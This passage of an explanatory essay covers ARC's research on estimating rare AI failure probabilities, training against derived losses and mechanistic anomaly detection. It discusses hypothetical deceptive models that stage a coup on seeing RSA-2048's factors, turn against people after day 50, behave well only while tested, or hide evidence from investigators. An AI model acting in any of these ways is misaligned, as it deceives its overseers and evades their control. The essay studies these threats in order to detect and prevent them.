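Learning about the data from examples seems to break the Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) own rule about unseen cases. Winer, writing for ARC, admits that the word "mechanistic" becomes even more confusing here. Nobody can deduce how often people ask a chatbot for homework help or relationship advice, so someone has to count those requests.

Winer treats the two differently because gradient descent has heavily optimised the model's parameters to look good to us, and possibly to fool us, while nothing has optimised the parameters of nature in that way. A sample of the data may be unrepresentative by chance, but it has not been selected to mislead us. Winer makes an exception for data poisoning, in which someone deliberately plants misleading examples. The reason is also weaker when a model influences its own inputs, as in a long conversation,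 because optimising the model then affects the data too.

Winer's simplest example has inputs x from a Gaussian whose variance is known but whose mean is not. We have T examples of x and want the average of some function f(x). Instead of averaging f over the examples, we can take two steps:

1. Average the examples themselves to estimate the unknown mean.
2. Calculate the average of f over a Gaussian with that mean.

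In the first step, we learn something about the data. The second step is a derivation and does not rely on the assumption that f behaves the same way on unseen inputs as on seen ones.

Suppose f is a ReLU and x is Gaussian with mean m and variance 1. The average of ReLU(x) is then m·Φ(m) + φ(m), where φ is the standard bell-curve density and Φ(m) is the area under that curve to the left of m. If 100 examples average 0.1, the estimate is 0.1 × 0.540 + 0.397, or 0.451. If the true mean is 0, the right answer is 0.399, so an error of 0.1 in the mean causes an error of about 0.05 in the result.

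The table compares the two methods for 100 examples and a true mean of 0. The second row is for a function that returns 1 when x is above 3 and 0 otherwise.

| Quantity | True value | Typical error of sampling | Typical error of fitting the mean, then deriving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of ReLU(x) | 0.399 | 0.058 | 0.050 |
| Chance that x is above 3 | 0.00135 | 0.0037 | 0.0004 |

Both squared errors are proportional to 1/T, so the derivation still needs data, but it uses the data more efficiently. With many examples, its squared error equals sampling's squared error times the squared correlation between x and f(x). For the ReLU this factor is 0.73, so sampling would need about 136 examples to match the derivation's accuracy with 100. For the rare event, sampling would need nearly 7,000. There is an 87 per cent chance that none of 100 examples is above 3, in which case sampling gives an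 estimate of 0.

All of this relies on the inputs being Gaussian. Suppose instead that one input in 100 is exactly 5 and the rest come from a standard Gaussian. About 1.1 per cent of inputs are then above 3. The fitted mean approaches 0.05 as we collect more examples, and the derivation gives 0.16 per cent, about a seventh of the true figure. More data would correct the sampled estimate but not the derived one.

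Winer acknowledges that the method probably needs some prior assumption about what kind of distribution the data come from. This could be a Gaussian, or something more complex, such as a Gaussian passed through a generative network of known depth with random parameters. But ARC would need a description of real text good enough to include the rare prompts that might trigger dangerous behaviour, because those are the cases where it most wants to do better than sampling.

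### What has been tested

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has not shown that this division between data and computation works for a model trained on real data. The results it announced in May 2026 are for random networks with Gaussian inputs. In June, Winer wrote that ARC had spent very little time on real data, although it now saw the problem as a series of bounded technical questions. In *Explaining computational phenomena*, a talk at the end of August, Christiano (2026) described the work on explanations as preliminary even for simple computational systems.

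Christiano thinks ARC could test its approach to real data fairly quickly once it can explain networks in purely computational settings. If the project fails, he expects it to fail in those settings too, where ARC could not attribute the failure to an empirical regularity. This order is sensible, but it leaves the answer to Matolcsi's main objection untested for now.

Matolcsi suspected that empirical regularities would cause trouble even earlier, as soon as ARC wanted one method to explain many different networks. Christiano's new position implies that these regularities should not cause trouble as long as the tasks are purely computational. Matolcsi said that a single method for several networks doing different algorithmic tasks would be extremely impressive and would give some hope for realistic models. ARC does not yet have such a method, and has not fully explained the 432-parameter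 network that does one of these tasks.

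## What could be done with a derivation that nobody can read?

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) intends its explanations for other programs to use, so nobody would have to read them. Winer set out ARC's plan in June 2026. A program would build the explanation while the model trains, and an estimator would use it to calculate the probability that the model causes a catastrophe. Gradient descent would then adjust the model until that probability was acceptably small. The explanation might also show when a result looks good for an unusual reason, though this part of the plan is optional.

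### Failures too rare to sample

Suppose a developer can run 10,000 tests and sees no failures. If the true failure rate is 1 in 100,000, the tests will give this result about 90 per cent of the time. If the rate is 1 in a trillion, they will give it almost every time, so they can hardly distinguish the two rates. At a billion uses a day, however, a rate of 1 in 100,000 means 10,000 failures a day, while 1 in a trillion means about one every three years.

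With N runs, sampling cannot usefully estimate probabilities below about 1/N. For a small probability p, the typical error of a sampled estimate is √(p/N). When p is below 1/N, this error is larger than p, so guessing zero is more accurate.

Failures that are rare in testing can also become common after a model's release. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) mentions attackers who choose inputs to cause failures, and models that check for signs that testing is over.

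### Rare outputs of small transformers

Wu and Hilton tested four ways of getting below the 1-in-N limit on language models with one, two and four layers. They used eight simple rules to generate random prompts, such as strings of English words or hexadecimal characters, and drew every token independently. Each method had to estimate how often a model would choose one particular token, out of a vocabulary of 48,262, as the next one. For each model and rule, they picked 256 tokens with true probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion, which they had measured with about 4.3 billion runs. Each method was limited to 65,536 runs.

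Two of the methods use importance sampling, which draws inputs from a distribution that favours the rare event and then corrects for the bias. Suppose the event happens exactly when a certain word is in the prompt, and the word has a chance of 1 in a million. We could draw prompts so that half of them contain the word. Such prompts are then 500,000 times too common, so we count each one as 1/500,000 of an event. The average over all runs is 1/2 × 1/500,000, which is 1 in a million. One method uses gradients to choose which tokens to favour at each position separately. The other moves from one whole prompt to the next by replacing one token at a time, so it can also find combinations of tokens that together trigger the event.

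Quadratic logit decomposition (QLD) records the model's final internal activations on random prompts and splits each one into two uncorrelated parts, one along a direction that favours the target token and one containing everything else. It presumes that the two parts are independent, so it pairs every first part with every second part, which turns 65,536 real activations into 4.3 billion synthetic ones.

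Suppose the model outputs the target token only when both parts are unusual enough, and that this happens independently for each part in 1 prompt out of 10,000. The true probability is then 1 in 100 million. The sample should contain about 6.6 suitable examples of each part. Pairing every first part with every second part gives 4.3 billion pairs, of which about 43 are suitable, so QLD's estimate is also about 1 in 100 million. QLD is only partly a derivation, because it relies on the assumption that parts outside the sample resemble those in it.

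The fourth method, a simple baseline, treats the gap between the target's score and the highest score as Gaussian. It barely improved on giving every token the same well-chosen answer, which is roughly what plain sampling could achieve. QLD did better, and both kinds of importance sampling did better still. Matolcsi calls this a negative result for ARC's methods.

Wu and Hilton remain interested in methods like QLD because importance sampling has to find inputs that trigger the event, which can be infeasible. Their example is a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, a scrambled string of 256 bits. Nobody knows a practical way to find an input with a chosen hash, but treating the hash as random gives a probability of 1 in 2²⁵⁶ for any given hash.

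Later results are less favourable to searching for inputs. Many of the estimates Wu and Hilton compared were zero, which their scoring rule could not handle, so they adjusted every method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities. Nobody could make this adjustment in practice, because it requires knowing the true probabilities. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) used a scoring rule that doesn't need the adjustment, and found that the search methods often returned zero for the rarest tokens, while QLD tended to overestimate.

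Parulekar and Liu also introduced a method that splits a rare event into a chain of more common ones. For example, nine steps with a 1 in 10 chance each give a probability of 1 in a billion. When the score penalised overestimates and underestimates about equally, their method beat QLD and both search methods on the one-layer and four-layer models, and tied with QLD on the two-layer model. When the score penalised underestimates much more, QLD did best because it tends to overestimate. Their method samples from a distribution fitted to the model's activations, so it is not a derivation either. Parulekar and Liu warn that its estimates are not certified bounds.

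### Rare outputs of random networks

The best result for an actual derivation is on random networks. Wu and colleagues took networks of width 256 with four hidden layers and replaced the last ReLU with a threshold that returns 1 if its input is above 3 and 0 otherwise, so the average output is the probability that the input is above 3. They estimated this probability by third-order cumulant propagation, using about as much arithmetic as running the network 5,695 times. With that much arithmetic, sampling could only estimate probabilities down to about 1 in 5,700.

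At probabilities 100 times below the limit, around 1 in 570,000, the derived estimates had a typical error of less than 30 per cent. Sampling would need about six million runs to match that. The derivation continued to beat every other method in the comparison until the probability was nearly 10,000 times below the limit, or about 1 in 57 million.

This is strong evidence that a derivation can estimate what sampling cannot. But a large value in a random network is the sum of many small contributions, which a few statistics describe well. In a trained model with a hidden switch, almost all the risk could come from one exceptional path.

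### Unknown correlations and vanishing probabilities

Matolcsi imagines a model that behaves catastrophically only when a prompt is extremely untrue, unnecessary and unkind all at once. Suppose each quality appears in 2 out of 10,000 sampled prompts. Under a presumption of independence, the chance of all three is 8 in a trillion. If they always appear together, the chance is 2 in 10,000, which is 25 million times higher. The correct figure depends on the people who write the prompts, so it may not be derivable from the weights.

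ARC usually replies that the estimate only has to be as good as the information in the model allows. A model that plans to misbehave when it sees a signal presumably contains some estimate of how likely the signal is. Matolcsi considers this reasonable, but notes that it means giving up on estimating accidental misbehaviour, since a model need not contain an estimate of how often users will provoke it. Matolcsi also doubts that following distributions through a network is a good way to extract an estimate that the model uses only when planning.

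A correct estimate may still be too small to act on. In an old example of Christiano's, a model behaves well until someone factors RSA-2048, a 617-digit number published as a factoring challenge. When the model sees the prime factors, it stages a coup. If the test distribution includes random strings of 1,024 bits, the length of each factor, the chance that a string is one of the two factors is about 1 in 10³⁰⁸. Any realistic error in the estimate would be far larger than that, so training to lower the estimate would probably not remove the behaviour. According to Matolcsi, ARC accepts that worst cases like this need a more sophisticated method, but has not proposed one.

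### What counts as a catastrophe?

An estimator also needs a formal definition of the event, but that definition can refer to another model's output. Wu and Hilton suggest defining "the model writes buggy code" as the event that GPT-4, when asked whether the code contains bugs, ends its answer with "yes".

The estimate then includes the judge's mistakes. If the judge wrongly objects to one harmless output in a million, and the true rate of catastrophes is one in a billion, mistakes make up 99.9 per cent of the estimate. Wu and Hilton recognise a version of this problem. To catch a model that behaves well only during tests, they would use a distribution of inputs wide enough to include any situation the model might encounter after release. To avoid false positives on such a wide range of inputs, the definition of catastrophe would have to be so strict that no model could satisfy it by accident.

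A commenter on *Returning to ARC* made a more basic objection, that whether conduct is aligned depends on people and circumstances outside the computation. An employee who departs from a manager's instructions may be showing good judgement or disobeying, depending on the purpose of the instructions, whether the manager was mistaken and whether the employee could have asked. The commenter argues that no amount of detail about a model's weights can settle this. Derivations could still help with narrower questions, such as whether a system took an irreversible action without confirmation.

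In the same discussion, Christiano suggests a definition that leaves the judgement to people. The estimator would calculate the chance that something would look horribly wrong if someone investigated an incident, and this chance should rise sharply when a model starts trying to take over. This definition would fail if the model could also hide the evidence from investigators. Winer suggests having the AI defer to the user's later judgement on hard questions. The AI could then gain approval by influencing the user rather than by improving the world, and ARC would have to distinguish the two. Winer calls this the most neglected part of ARC's agenda.

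The commenter is right that a derivation cannot determine which standard to use. Ordinary tests have the same limitation, since someone has to decide what counts as passing. But a more accurate estimate makes a bad standard more dangerous if developers then train a model against it.

### Training against a derived loss

Ordinary training can't correct a failure that never appears in its samples. A derived estimate of the failure's probability is a formula in the weights, so gradient descent can reduce it directly. If an output above 25 is dangerous for the neuron with weights 3 and 4, the chance of one on Gaussian inputs is about 1 in 3.5 million, and 10,000 samples would almost certainly contain none. Like the neuron's mean, this chance depends on the weights only through √(3² + 4²), and shrinking both weights by a tenth reduces it about twentyfold, to 1 in 72 million.

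Importance sampling can also guide training, but this means finding bad inputs and training on them, which developers already do in adversarial training. Wu and Hilton value methods like QLD partly because they could lower the probability of a failure without finding an input that causes it.

In a proof of concept, Wu and colleagues trained a network of width 8 to imitate a random network of width 16, which is called distillation. Both had four hidden layers. At each step, they derived the expected loss from the weights and followed its gradient. This worked, but it was slightly less efficient than ordinary training that used a similar amount of arithmetic per step. They suggest that the estimates may have become less reliable as training progressed, since the method has good guarantees only for random networks. Such narrow networks are also difficult for cumulant propagation. They did not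 test whether training this way prevents rare failures, which is the main reason to want it.

Derived losses have done better as a way to train directly for accuracy. Accuracy on a finite sample is normally a poor training target, because a tiny change in the weights usually doesn't change any of the answers, so the gradient is zero. Developers train on cross-entropy instead, which rewards confidence in the right answer. But a derived accuracy can vary smoothly with the weights. The error rate of the 10-parameter network does, for example, because it depends on the angle between two lines. *Deduction-Projection Estimators for Understanding Neural Networks* (Gabriel Wu, 2025) reports that derived estimates of accuracy often beat cross-entropy as a training target for small recurrent networks on a toy task.

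Training against an estimate can make the estimate less reliable. Suppose a catastrophe requires two conditions inside the network, each with a chance of 1 in 1,000, and the estimator treats them as independent, so it gives a chance of 1 in a million. If training made the conditions always occur together, the true chance would be 1 in 1,000, but the estimate would stay the same and training would not correct the problem. An estimator used in training must therefore stay accurate on the networks that training against it produces, which is much harder than being accurate on average over random networks.

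Matolcsi sees more promise in a looser version that uses the estimate only as a quantity to minimise. An attacker would look for input distributions with high estimated risk, and the model would train to reduce the risk on them. Matolcsi thinks experiments with much simpler estimators could be fairly useful. The attacker would still have a difficult task, because it would have to describe a whole distribution of realistic inputs without knowing any particular input that causes the failure.

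### Right answers for unusual reasons

Mechanistic anomaly detection would examine one input at a time. Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* applies it to the diamond in the vault, using a model that predicts what the cameras will show. The proposal works as follows:

1. Collect cases in which the diamond appears on camera and really is in the vault.
2. Find an explanation, from the model's weights, of why it predicts a diamond in these cases.
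3. When the model predicts a diamond in a new case, check whether the same explanation accounts for the prediction.

The normal explanation for why the diamond looks the same from one frame to the next might be that light reflects off a stable arrangement of atoms. If a thief swaps the diamond for a perfect fake between two frames, the pictures don't change, but the explanation no longer applies because the arrangement of atoms was not stable.

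This differs from looking for unusual inputs, because the network may process a strange input normally and an ordinary-looking one abnormally. It is also a possible answer to the RSA-2048 example, because the detector would have access to the factors once they appeared in an input and would not need to find them in advance. Developers could then shut the model down and retrain it on that case, unless even a temporary shutdown was too dangerous.

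False alarms are a serious difficulty. In a 2023 interview with Daniel Filan, Mark Xu, a researcher at ARC, discussed an AI that checks the date every day and plans to turn against people from day 50, but is trained only on the first 40 days. An explanation of its good behaviour must include the fact that the date is always before day 50, so the detector should raise an alarm when this stops being true. But the same rule would raise an alarm when a harmless program first encountered the year 2024.

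Xu replies that false alarms should be rare if new inputs come from the same distribution as the training data. After a million examples, any mechanism that has never appeared probably occurs in no more than about one case in a million, and more data would lower this limit. However, the limit applies to each mechanism separately. Suppose there are 10,000 harmless mechanisms, each occurring in 1 in 10 million inputs. A million examples would miss about 90 per cent of them, and together these would cause about 900 false alarms per million new inputs.

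No such limit applies when the inputs change. Xu hopes that a model will mostly handle new situations with familiar reasoning, as when it uses the same method to add larger numbers than it has seen before. Filan objected that a description general enough to cover new situations may also cover a model that always waits until it can take over and then does so. Xu called the objection extremely valid.

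Two mechanisms may also be hard to tell apart even when we know that both exist. Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* gives the example of the Fermat test for prime numbers, which checks whether aⁿ leaves the remainder a when divided by n, for a chosen number a. Every prime passes, but so does 561, which is 3 × 11 × 17, whatever a we choose, because 560 happens to be a multiple of 2, 10 and 16. Mathematicians have other tests that separate such numbers from primes, but a detector for neural networks would have to work without a special theory for each case.

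Researchers have tried simpler detectors based on statistics of a model's activations. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* reports that some separated normal from anomalous cases well on some tasks. These detectors do not rely on a derivation, so their results are not evidence that ARC's version would work.

In 2026 Winer admitted that nobody had turned the idea into a mathematically precise conjecture, let alone found serious evidence for it. Winer could not say even roughly how it would work and suspected that nobody else at ARC could either. Many colleagues were still optimistic, but ARC had mostly set the idea aside. There is no method to test until someone defines what it means for an explanation to apply to a single case.

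### Proofs, estimates and circuits in a safety argument

Before releasing a model, a developer may have to argue that it is safe enough for a particular use. The three kinds of explanation would support different claims in that argument. The Alignment Research Center has described its research as an attempt to combine mechanistic interpretability with formal verification.

| Explanation | Claim it could support | Main weakness |
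|---|---|---|
| Compact proof | The failure rate is below a certain limit | The limit may be too high to be useful |
| Heuristic estimate | The failure rate is probably about this size, even if it is too low to sample | An overlooked link could make the estimate badly wrong |
| Circuit description | These parts produce the behaviour, and these kinds of input may disrupt it | Other parts may matter on inputs that nobody tested |

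A compact proof is the easiest derivation to trust without reading, because a small program can check it. But the cubic proof for networks that pick the largest of twenty numbers allows more than 20 times as many failures as actually occur. A bound this loose could not show that failures are rarer than one in a million.

A circuit description doesn't give a failure rate, but people can read it and use it to design better tests. The circuit for closing nested lists led researchers to try long lists, where the model did make mistakes.

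Only a heuristic estimate could quantify very rare failures in a large model, and nobody has a program that can check whether the argument behind such an estimate is good. A high estimate would be a useful warning, since developers could investigate it before release, but a low one is harder to rely on. Developers could test the estimator on failures common enough to sample, but to trust it on rare ones they would have to assume that unseen cases resemble seen ones.
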